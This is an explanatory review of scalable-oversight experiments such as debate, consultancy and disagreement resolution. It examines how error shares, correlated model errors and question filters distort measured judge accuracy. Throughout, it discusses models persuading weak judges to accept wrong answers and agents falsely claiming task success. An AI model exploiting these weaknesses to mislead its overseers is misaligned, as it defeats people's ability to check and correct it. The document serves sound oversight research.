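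Participants could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent. Talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave to its earlier answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right, but still by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They finished at 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the rest, and the difference in improvement was not significant. But they did significantly better on the questions the model had earlier answered wrong (p < .001), with no matching loss on the other questions. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the whole four-point gap came from the quarter of questions the model had answered wrong, the arguments raised accuracy on those questions by about 16 points. If the model had answered half the questions wrong, the same improvement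 would have raised overall accuracy by eight points and been much easier to detect.

The error share affected another measure, the Brier score, in the opposite direction. This score is the squared error of the probabilities people state, so lower is better. Participants who had not seen the arguments scored 0.329, against 0.376 for those who had. They trusted the model more, which improved their score because the model was right three times out of four. Recchia and colleagues warn that the result may not hold under other conditions.

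A second study by the same researchers replaced the conversation with a fixed written answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, so the model could not change its answer. The 106 freelancers who took part answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of questions to look into, written by GPT-4. Those with the list averaged 73% correct, and those without it averaged 74%. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

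Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Similar scores can come from very different behaviour. People who rely heavily on the model will do much worse if it is wrong more often, while people who do their own research will be affected only if the questions also get harder.

Recchia and colleagues say in the March 2026 version of their paper that their null results apply to the simple protocols they tested and provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

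### Making the adviser wrong half the time

In its original form, consultancy assigns the model the wrong answer to argue for on half the questions. Researchers often use the judge's accuracy under consultancy as the baseline for debate.

Kenton and colleagues used this baseline and found that debate outperformed it on every type of task. But they acknowledged that the baseline is probably easy to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue more bluntly that the result amounts to showing that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

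Debate could beat consultancy without teaching the judge anything. For example, a judge might be right 60% of the time alone but believe a lone adviser 80% of the time, whichever side the adviser is on. In forced consultancy, the judge is right in 80% of the cases where the adviser is right and 20% of those where the adviser is wrong, for an average of 50%. In a debate, the two sides are equally persuasive and cancel out, so the judge relies on their original view and scores 60%. Debate therefore scores ten points higher than consultancy but no higher than the judge alone.

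Similarly, on tasks where everyone had the same information, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

The main argument for having the overseen model be wrong 50% of the time is statistical. Recchia and colleagues point out that this gives an experiment equal power to detect differences on right and wrong answers. Their design had three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the 95% margin of error was about 3 points for the share of right answers accepted and about 7 points for the share of wrong answers rejected. Splitting the same 768 judgments evenly would have reduced the margin for wrong answers to about 5 points. If the model were wrong only 5% of the time, 768 judgments would include 38 wrong answers, and that margin would be around 15 points.

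With an even split, a judge also gains nothing by always accepting or always rejecting answers, since both score 50%. A higher score requires some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which may come from the protocol or from what the judge already knew.

In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the adviser chooses its own answer, so the error share is how often that choice is wrong. Roger's version also trains the adviser to be convincing, which makes open consultancy harder to beat. Kenton and colleagues left out this training, and so did Recchia and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues note that even this weaker version is difficult to beat reliably.

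Kenton and colleagues created their open version by filtering data from the forced version, in which they had run every question twice, once with the adviser arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. They asked the adviser model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, each question directly and kept only the run in which it had argued for the answer it gave. They discarded no debates, because every debate already contained both sides. Instead, they labelled the debater arguing for the model's answer as the protagonist.

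The filter alone changed the result, since the debates were the same and the consultancy transcripts were a subset of the old ones. Forced consultancy had lost to debate on every type of task, but open consultancy beat debate on tasks where only the advisers could read the source article and roughly tied with it on the rest.

As with the two imaginary protocols, the separate rates explain the result. Judges did somewhat better in open consultancy than in open debate when the model had picked the right answer, but much better in debate when it had picked the wrong one. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right often enough for consultancy's smaller advantage to balance or outweigh debate's larger one. Kenton and colleagues still consider the result favourable to debate, because the most important thing in training is that a weak judge notices when a stronger model is wrong.

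The filter also changed which wrong answers the judges saw. In forced consultancy, many wrong answers are assigned to a model that would have answered correctly on its own, and models trained to be honest may argue badly for such answers. In open consultancy, the model argues for its own mistakes, which tend to occur on harder questions, and its arguments may be more convincing. A rejection rate measured in forced consultancy may therefore overstate how often judges reject a model's own mistakes, and adjusting the share of wrong answers afterwards would not correct that.

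### Letting the model make its own mistakes

In a May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, the error share came from the overseen model's own mistakes. A strong model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In debate, the same strong model also played the critic, while in consultancy the proposer defended its answer alone. Both protocols used the same initial answers, so the error share could not favour either one.

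They tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. Their published counts of each type of error are detailed enough to work out both rates. (The consultancy figures in the last row are approximate, because those runs covered more problems.)

| Strong model and judge | Error share | Right answers accepted, consultancy → debate | Wrong answers rejected, consultancy → debate | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
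|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 99% → 100% | 51% → 78% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 39% | 96% → 99% | 30% → 53% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 26% | 95% → 95% | 39% → 67% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 32% | 93% → 95% | 58% → 58% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 35% | 84% → 88% | 62% → 57% | −0.2 |

Debate significantly improved macro-F1 in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Almost all the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that false positives, meaning wrong answers that the judge accepted, fell by 7 to 10 points as a share of all verdicts. As a share of the wrong answers alone, they fell by 23 to 28 points.

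With debate, the judges in all five pairings were also 12 to 29 points more accurate than they would have been by deferring to the overseen model. The overseen models were wrong more often than in the studies by Recchia and colleagues, and the judges could check a program or a puzzle themselves.

Debate helped in the pairings that met two conditions and did not help in the others. The first condition is that the critic must assess answers better than the judge does alone. As a critic, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 99% of right answers and rejected 78% of wrong ones, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 83% and rejected 64% alone. After a debate, Gemini 3 Flash performed almost exactly as well as the critic. The critic gpt-oss-120B rejected only 47% of wrong answers, while its judge rejected 60% alone, so the judge had little to gain from the critic's arguments.

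The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of transcripts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. No human checked these labels, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain differences that large.

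Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the comparison can't show whether either would be enough alone. Another experiment supports the first condition. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen model as the judge of the same transcripts, it was much better than the smaller model at assessing answers without a critic, and the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The gain also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

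The Claude pairing contains a real counterpart to the imaginary Protocols A and B. When Opus 4.5 saw only the proposer's answer, it accepted 65% of right answers and rejected 60% of wrong ones. After it also read the proposer's speeches defending the answer, it accepted 96% of right answers but rejected only 30% of wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. This rise doesn't by itself show that one-sided advocacy helps, because the same speeches would have lowered accuracy if slightly more than half of the proposer's answers had been wrong.

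### Scores that don't depend on the error share

Macro-F1 did not reward Opus 4.5 for becoming more trusting. It was about 0.62 both before and after the proposer's speeches.

Macro-F1 still depends on the error share. For each verdict, it combines the share of cases the judge found with the share of the judge's verdicts that were correct, and the second share changes with the mix of right and wrong answers. Protocol B has the higher macro-F1 when half the answers are wrong (0.77 against 0.65), but Protocol A does when a tenth are wrong (0.69 against 0.65). Comparing two protocols on the same answers, as Elasky and colleagues did, is therefore fair at that error share, but comparing macro-F1 scores across experiments with different error shares is not.

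Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, doesn't depend on how often the overseen model is wrong. It is 67.5% for Protocol A and 77.5% for Protocol B, which would also be their ordinary accuracy if half the answers were wrong. However, it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, and they may not be equally harmful. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer worse in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

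Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues approach the problem from the overseen model's side. They ask how much better a model would score by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood, and call the answer the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for it. The two come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. OpenTrust gets zero, because the judge believes the model completely either way.

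The error share does not appear in the formula, so the experimenter does not need to decide how often the adviser should be wrong. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues see this as an advantage over open consultancy too, because the natural error share of current models may not predict that of future models well.

The logarithmic version also gives 0.29 to a second judge, who believes truthful models with probability 0.08 and lying ones with probability 0.06, even though this judge rejects almost everything. The researchers' experiments used Brier scores instead, mainly to avoid infinite values. The formula then simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false), which gives 0.40 for the first judge and 0.04 for the second. If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, this is balanced accuracy rescaled to run from −2 to 2.

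They tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the debaters and advisers. Four variants of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge alone, scored as if the model were rewarded for agreeing with whatever the judge already believed, got 1.24. A single one-sided argument scored 1.23, and four variants of consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

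Debate's advantage over the unaided judge is therefore much smaller than its advantage over consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute the low consultancy scores to the judge's questions, which they think give the consultant more opportunity to manipulate the judge. But they also told the consultants, and not the debaters, that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, so the low scores could partly reflect consultants being more dishonest than debaters.

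Like forced consultancy, the measure requires the experimenter to tell a model to argue for a false answer. The result is useful only if the model does so about as well as one that was really trying to deceive.

### More failures and harder cases at once

Experimenters sometimes change the error share and the difficulty of the cases together, which makes the resulting drop in accuracy hard to interpret. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI judges on records of agents operating a computer. The judge reads the agent's thoughts and actions, looks at the last few screenshots, and decides whether the agent completed its task. The full set has 1,019 records, 57% of them failures.

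From these they selected a harder set, OSReward-Hard, with 284 records. Most are cases the human annotators had disagreed on, and senior reviewers checked each one again. The researchers also raised the share of failures to 70% to show how easily judges believe an agent that wrongly claims success.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge on the full set, scored 89.7% there but 69.7% on the hard set. A judge that answered "fail" every time would also score 69.7% on the hard set, while one that accepted every answer would score 30%. When most of the answers are wrong, the baseline should therefore be a judge that rejects everything.

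Almost none of the 20-point drop came from the extra failures. On the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of successes and rejected 88.9% of failures. At those rates, it would have scored 89.6% on a set with 70% failures. The selected cases were harder, and both rates fell to about 70%. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two rates, was therefore also about 70%, compared with 50% for a judge that always answers "fail".

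The mix of successes and failures matters more for a more lenient judge. On the full set, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of successes but rejected only 46.3% of failures. Raising the share of failures to 70% would alone have lowered its accuracy from 69.4% to 62.4%. The harder cases lowered it further, to 31.1%.

The mix of successes and failures also affects how the judges rank. On the hard set, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 63.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 59.2%. GPT-5.2 accepted only 30.2% of the successes and rejected 77.3% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 53.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 90.7% and rejected 45.5%, for a balanced accuracy of 68.1%. If the hard set had been about 70% successes rather than 70% failures, the same rates would have put Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead by 77% to 44%.

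Sun and colleagues call raw accuracy on the hard set a trap and publish both rates and the balanced accuracy alongside it. Readers can then separate the effect of harder cases from the effect of more failures, and recalculate the scores for settings where agents fail less often.

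## Keeping only the questions on which models disagree

Fixing the error share requires an answer key, but comparing two models' answers does not. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

Disagreement also shows where an overseer's attention is most useful. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, their label matched the majority of 100 human annotators 91% of the time. On the rest, the models' majority vote matched the human majority only about 63% of the time.

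When models already disagree, the experimenter also doesn't have to assign a model an answer it would not have given. Models often argue badly for such answers. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes a project in which people with no programming experience were to judge debates about code. The team dropped it after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when they defend positions that match their prior beliefs, although their arguments against those beliefs got higher quality ratings.

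### Two experts, one of them right

Jiang and colleagues used this filter to compare debate with a new protocol called disagreement resolution. Two strong models, the experts, first answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning. For up to five rounds, each expert reads the other's latest reasoning, lists the points of conflict, decides which argument is stronger on each point, and either keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree. A weaker model, the judge, then reads the result and gives the final answer.

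In the debate condition, the experts had to defend their first answers throughout. In a third condition, double consultancy, each expert argued for its own answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge read both.

The questions came from three difficult benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry), SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (more than 100 subjects). Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of experts and kept a question for a pair only if exactly one expert in that pair had answered it correctly. This left six subsets totaling 620 questions, counting a question twice if it was kept for both pairs. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B were the judges, and the table shows the average of their scores (in %).

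| Experts and benchmark | Questions | Judge alone | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution | Stronger expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4: GPQA | 126 | 25.4 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| SuperGPQA | 153 | 16.4 | 60.2 | 64.1 | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 16.0 | 39.5 | 57.4 | 38.1 | 63.6 |
| *Average for this pair* | 367 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
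| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking: GPQA | 101 | 22.8 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 75.8 | 65.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 72 | 18.1 | 44.0 | 54.9 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 80 | 18.8 | 37.0 | 53.1 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| *Average for this pair* | 253 | 19.9 | 46.3 | 54.6 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| *Overall average* | 620 | 19.6 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of subset and judge, and in 8 of them the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

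### What the filter does to the scores

Exactly one expert is right on every question, so their accuracies must add up to 100%. GPT-4o averaged 35.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 64.4%. These figures are a poor measure of the experts' general accuracy, since even if two experts were each right 90% of the time overall, their accuracies would still add up to 100% on the questions where only one was right.

A judge who chooses between the experts' answers by coin toss scores 50%, and a judge who always follows the stronger expert scores 64.6%. Debate did no better than the coin toss. Disagreement resolution did 12 points better than the coin toss but 2.5 points worse than following the stronger expert.

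The unaided judge's 19.6% isn't comparable with any of these scores, because that judge chose among all the listed options. GPQA questions have four options, and on the GPQA subsets the unaided judges averaged 24.1%, about what guessing would give. Of the 42.5 points between the unaided judge and disagreement resolution, about 30 could come from narrowing the choice to the experts' two answers. This narrowing is a benefit of consulting experts, but it doesn't come from their discussion. In a better baseline, the judge would see both answers without any arguments.

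With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution scored 56.5%, well below the 64.4% scored by Claude, the stronger expert. With GLM and Kimi, it scored 67.6%, slightly above the 64.9% scored by Kimi, the stronger expert in that pair, but that lead is only about seven questions out of 253 and could easily be luck. The results differed more clearly by benchmark than by pair. Disagreement resolution beat the stronger expert on GPQA with both pairs, and did not beat it on either of the other benchmarks with either pair.

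The worst result was on Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude. Claude started with the right answer on 64% of those questions, but the protocol ended with the right answer on only 38%. Since the two experts nearly always finished in agreement, Claude must have given up a right answer in at least about a quarter of the discussions.

An overseer can't tell which expert is right on a particular question, but can learn which expert is stronger from a modest number of questions with known answers. Claude and Kimi were the stronger experts on all three benchmarks.

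Jiang and colleagues checked whether this imbalance explained their result. They dropped questions at random until each expert was right on about half, so that following either one would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution then averaged 58.8% and debate averaged 42.4%, with disagreement resolution ahead in 11 of 12 comparisons. The discussions therefore did more than reproduce the stronger expert's answers. But a real overseer could still follow the stronger expert, and the balanced set removes that option.

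The judge's own contribution was tiny. In a simplified form, the paper's formula for disagreement resolution is

judge's accuracy ≈ P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree) × q

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so *q* hardly matters. GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, which is close to plain deference, even though the agreed answer was wrong more than a third of the time. The 62.1% mostly measures how well two strong models settle their differences, and says little about whether a weak judge can supervise them.

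The filter uses only one answer from each expert, so the experts' accuracy also regresses to the mean when they answer again. Suppose that both experts independently have a 60% chance of being right on every question. On the questions where exactly one was right, they average 50%, but they will average 60% if they answer those questions again. If their chance is 30%, their average will fall from 50% to 30%.

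Disagreement resolution, unlike debate, lets the experts change their answers, so some of the difference between the protocols may come just from reconsidering. This might also help explain the poor result on Humanity's Last Exam, where frontier models at the time scored only about 20% to 40%. An experimenter could test the effect of reconsidering alone by having each expert review its answer without seeing the other's.

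### From the disagreements to the whole pool

If *d* is the share of questions in the pool on which the models disagree, then

effect on the pool = d × (effect where they disagree) + (1 − d) × (effect where they agree)

Disagreement resolution beat debate by about 13 points on the questions in the test. If such questions make up 20% of the pool and the two methods score the same on the other 80%, the gain over the whole pool is 2.6 points. A loss of 3.25 points on the other 80% would cancel that gain. By the same arithmetic, the 2.5-point deficit against the stronger expert shrinks to half a point over the whole pool.

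Real disagreements are messier than this, because two models can disagree and both be wrong. Here is a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions:

| The two experts' answers | Questions | What the overseer sees | In a test that requires one right expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 500 | Agreement | No |
| One right, one wrong | 200 | Disagreement | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 120 | Disagreement | No |
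| Both wrong, with the same answer | 180 | Agreement | No |

A 13-point gain on the 200 tested questions means 26 more right answers. But the overseer sees 320 disagreements and can't tell which 200 include a right answer. If the protocol gains nothing on the other 120, its gain across all 320 is about 8 points.

On those 120 questions, a judge who has to choose between the experts will always be wrong, whereas one who may reject both could avoid the error. Jiang and colleagues did let the judge answer "neither" in double consultancy, but that answer was always wrong on the questions they kept. Their filter therefore penalises a judge for scepticism that would help on the questions it removed.

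A protocol that does well when one expert is right can do badly when neither is. In a study posted in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had two models propose solutions to programming problems. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were correct 62% of the time after two separate consultancies, but only 11% of the time after a debate. The judge apparently took a confident argument between two solutions as a sign that one of them worked. A gap that large on the 120 questions in the example would amount to about 60 verdicts, more than twice the 26 right answers the protocol gained elsewhere. Their result comes from one benchmark and concerns debate, so it doesn't show that disagreement resolution has the same weakness, but a test that keeps only questions on which one expert is right couldn't detect that weakness.

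### Mistakes that both models make

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because an overseer who looks only at disagreements will never see those 180 questions. The count of 180 depends on the assumption that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this 60% rate as the average among 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions, where wrong options picked at random would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

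Models share wrong answers more often in some subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that continues, disagreement between models will reveal a smaller share of their errors as they improve.

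Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what this means for oversight in the simplest case, where two models each accept or reject the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

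If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they accept the same 4% of false claims, and disagreement exposes 80% of each model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the overlap rises to 8.8%, and disagreement exposes only 56%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured this with 15 open models on five datasets. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. On average, disagreement between two models exposed 39% or 43% of the more accurate one's errors, depending on the type of probe. The models' written answers did worse than the probes. When the researchers adjusted both methods to call equally many claims true, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims according to their written answers and 9.1% according to one type of probe.

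Pairing models from different families helped very little. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share was slightly higher across families. This is because the correlation affects only the second term of the formula, while the first depends entirely on how often each model is wrong. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore help more than choosing a more different one.

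Models from different companies also make similar errors outside question-answering. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Adding more models catches more errors, but with quickly diminishing returns. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

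effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where *k* is the number of models. For the nine judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, the answer is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, although fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those, all nine gave the same wrong label, so there was no disagreement to notice. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since a third of the pairs were ones on which the human annotators were most divided.

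How often models share a wrong answer depends heavily on the type of question. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often a small panel of models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, but it happened on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Two models that get a competition mathematics problem wrong will usually reach different numbers, whereas multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, and one is often especially tempting.

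In a simplified version of Liu's model, each question has one such tempting answer, and a model that errs picks it with probability *s*. The chance that *M* models all give that answer is the chance that they all err, multiplied by *s* to the power *M*. If *s* is 0.8, two models that are both wrong will both pick the tempting answer 64% of the time, and four models that are all wrong will all pick it 41% of the time.

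A protocol that picks among wrong answers can't produce a right one, even when the answers differ. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). They also all failed the same 12.7% of GPQA questions asked without answer options. Any two of these models would both be wrong at least that often, and a test that requires one expert to be right would leave out all of those questions.

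Running one model several times and keeping the questions on which its answers vary could save money, but it would miss even more wrong answers. In an audit by Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, many users ran GPT-4.1 on GPQA questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

An experimenter can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted in their written answers were false, and this check could prove an error in at least 2% to 11%. The check misses cases where both models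 accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those look the same as a pair of right answers. To find those errors, an experimenter has to check questions on which the models agree, using an answer key or a specialist.

### When a test on disagreements is the right test

A defender of the filter can reply that disagreement resolution is only meant to run when models disagree, so an organisation choosing a protocol to resolve disagreements should care about the difference on those questions, however rare they are.

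That is a good defence of the limited claim that a weak judge does better with disagreement resolution than with debate when two experts disagree and one of them is right. The claim depends on the judge being weak. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude as the experts and added GPT-4 as a third judge. They found that disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each benchmark but trailed it by about three points for the two stronger judges.

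The test would support a claim about all disagreements only if it also included the questions on which both experts are wrong and let the judge reject both answers. An overseer could filter questions this way without an answer key.

A claim about catching a strong model's mistakes needs even more evidence. Suppose the stronger expert is right on 130 of the 200 questions in the 1,000-question pool where exactly one expert is right. It then makes 370 mistakes in all. The experts disagree on 190 of those, about half. Even a protocol that always picked the right expert could correct only 70, because the second expert is also wrong on the other 300. The protocol would score 100% on the filtered test but leave about four-fifths of the stronger expert's mistakes uncorrected.

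Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposed answer, so it was never assigned to argue for a falsehood and they did not need to filter the questions. When critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong answers rather than inventing faults in right ones. A disagreement filter would have removed those cases, but here they counted against the protocol whenever the judge agreed with the critic.

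Running a protocol on every question is expensive, and most of the money goes on questions where the protocol makes little difference. A cheaper design would run it on every question where the models disagree and on a random sample of those where they agree, then weight each group's results by its share of the full question pool.

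## Keeping the questions that people find hard

Experimenters can also choose questions by how people, rather than models, answer them. The usual filter keeps questions that people with an advantage, such as expertise or plenty of time, get right and people without it get wrong. If experimenters selected only for questions that non-specialists get wrong, they would collect many that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Requiring specialists to get them right removes many of these.

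The two-sided filter gives an oversight experiment the gap it needs between people who know the answers and people who don't. But people, like model judges, sometimes get a question right or wrong by luck, and the filter favors questions on which specialists were lucky and non-specialists were unlucky. The answers used for filtering therefore make specialists look better than they are and non-specialists look worse.

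### Stories read in 45 seconds

The best-known debate experiments take their questions from a reading test called *QuALITY*. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to compose four-option questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The writers earned bonuses for questions that careful readers answered correctly but hurried readers got wrong.

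Five hurried readers tried each question. After reading the question and its options, they had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and then five seconds to answer. Other people read the whole text with no time limit, and each question had three of these careful readers in the training set and five in the development and test sets. The answer key was the majority vote of the careful readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues dropped 883 of the 7,620 questions because they had no majority answer or because most careful readers found them ambiguous or unanswerable.

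QuALITY-HARD consists of the 3,360 remaining questions that most of the five hurried readers got wrong. The debate experiments added a requirement that the careful readers be unanimous. Michael and colleagues kept a question only if every careful reader had answered it correctly, which meant three out of three for 59% of their questions and five out of five for the other 41%.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used the same rule and added others. For example, every careful reader had to find the question answerable and unambiguous, and the writer's own answer had to match the key. Both papers used only science fiction stories, so that judges could not rely on what they already knew. In both, judges chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

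### Experts and non-experts in science

GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA, selects questions by expertise instead of reading time. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the 198 of GPQA's 448 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. On GPQA as a whole, experts averaged about 65% and non-experts about 34%. GPQA Diamond has become a standard test for AI models, although some of its questions contain errors.

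### How much the filter exaggerates the gap

Suppose a careful reader's chance of answering a QuALITY-HARD question correctly follows a Beta(8,1) distribution, with an average of 89%. The formula used earlier for a judge's repeated attempts also works for different readers drawn from the same group. On questions that three out of three careful readers got right, a new careful reader would be right 11/12 of the time, or 92%. On questions that five out of five got right, the figure is 13/14, or 93%. The readers used for filtering scored 100% in both cases, because the filter removed every question that any of them got wrong.

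Beta(2,2) is a reasonable guess for the hurried readers. It implies that they get half of all questions right and that half of the questions end up in the hard set. About half did end up there, and the readers earned an average bonus of $1.03 per ten questions at $0.20 per right answer, so they got about half right.

| | Readers used for filtering | New readers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful readers (three out of three right) | 100% | 92% |
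| Hurried readers (most of five wrong) | 24% | 36% |
| Gap | 76 points | 56 points |

About 20 points of the apparent gap would therefore disappear if new people answered the same questions under the same conditions.

The exaggeration could be larger for GPQA Diamond, because the filter relies on only two experts and their accuracy is lower. Suppose an expert's chance of success varies across questions according to Beta(2,1), which averages 67%. A third expert would then be right on 80% of the questions that the first two both got right. If all the questions were equally hard for experts, the third expert would score only 67%. Suppose also that three non-experts try each question and have a 34% chance on every one. They would score 20% on the questions that most of them got wrong, but new non-experts would score 34% on those questions. With Beta(2,1) for the experts, the gap between experts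 and non-experts would shrink from 80 points (100% against 20%) to 46 (80% against 34%) when new people answered the selected questions.

An experimenter who wants to measure the real gap has to ask people whose answers played no part in the selection. Pang and colleagues did this for careful readers by having three new people answer each of 367 questions. The majority vote matched the answer key on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the rest.

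### Is 89% a lower bound for expert readers?

Khan and colleagues cited the 89% from QuALITY rather than measuring how well people do on their own questions when they can read the story. They argued that 89% should be a lower bound for expert performance because their questions had passed a stricter filter.

The filter raises the expected score only slightly, from 89% to 92% or 93% under Beta(8,1). For the mix of questions that Michael and colleagues used, the distribution predicts 92.2%, close to their estimate that an ideal judge would score about 92.5%. The match is partly luck, because they estimated how often the answer key is right, while the distribution predicts how often another careful reader would agree with it.

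The 89% is also a majority vote of three people, and a majority usually does better than one person. If each reader's chance follows Beta(5,1), a single careful reader averages 83%, and the majority of three is right about 89% of the time, as Pang and colleagues found. The stricter filter then gives these results:

| | Before the stricter filter | After three out of three | After five out of five |
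|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reader | 83% | 89% | 91% |
| Majority of three careful readers | 89% | 95% | 96% |

A single reader would therefore only just reach the supposed lower bound, while a majority of three would beat it comfortably. Both would do better with two options instead of four, because there would be two fewer wrong answers to choose. However, the 89% is based on only about 160 hard questions, with a margin of error of about five points. Khan and colleagues were probably right that experts would score at least 89% on their questions, but the true figure could be several points higher.

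The exact figure matters for judging how close debate brings people to expert performance. Khan and colleagues measured this for model judges with the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

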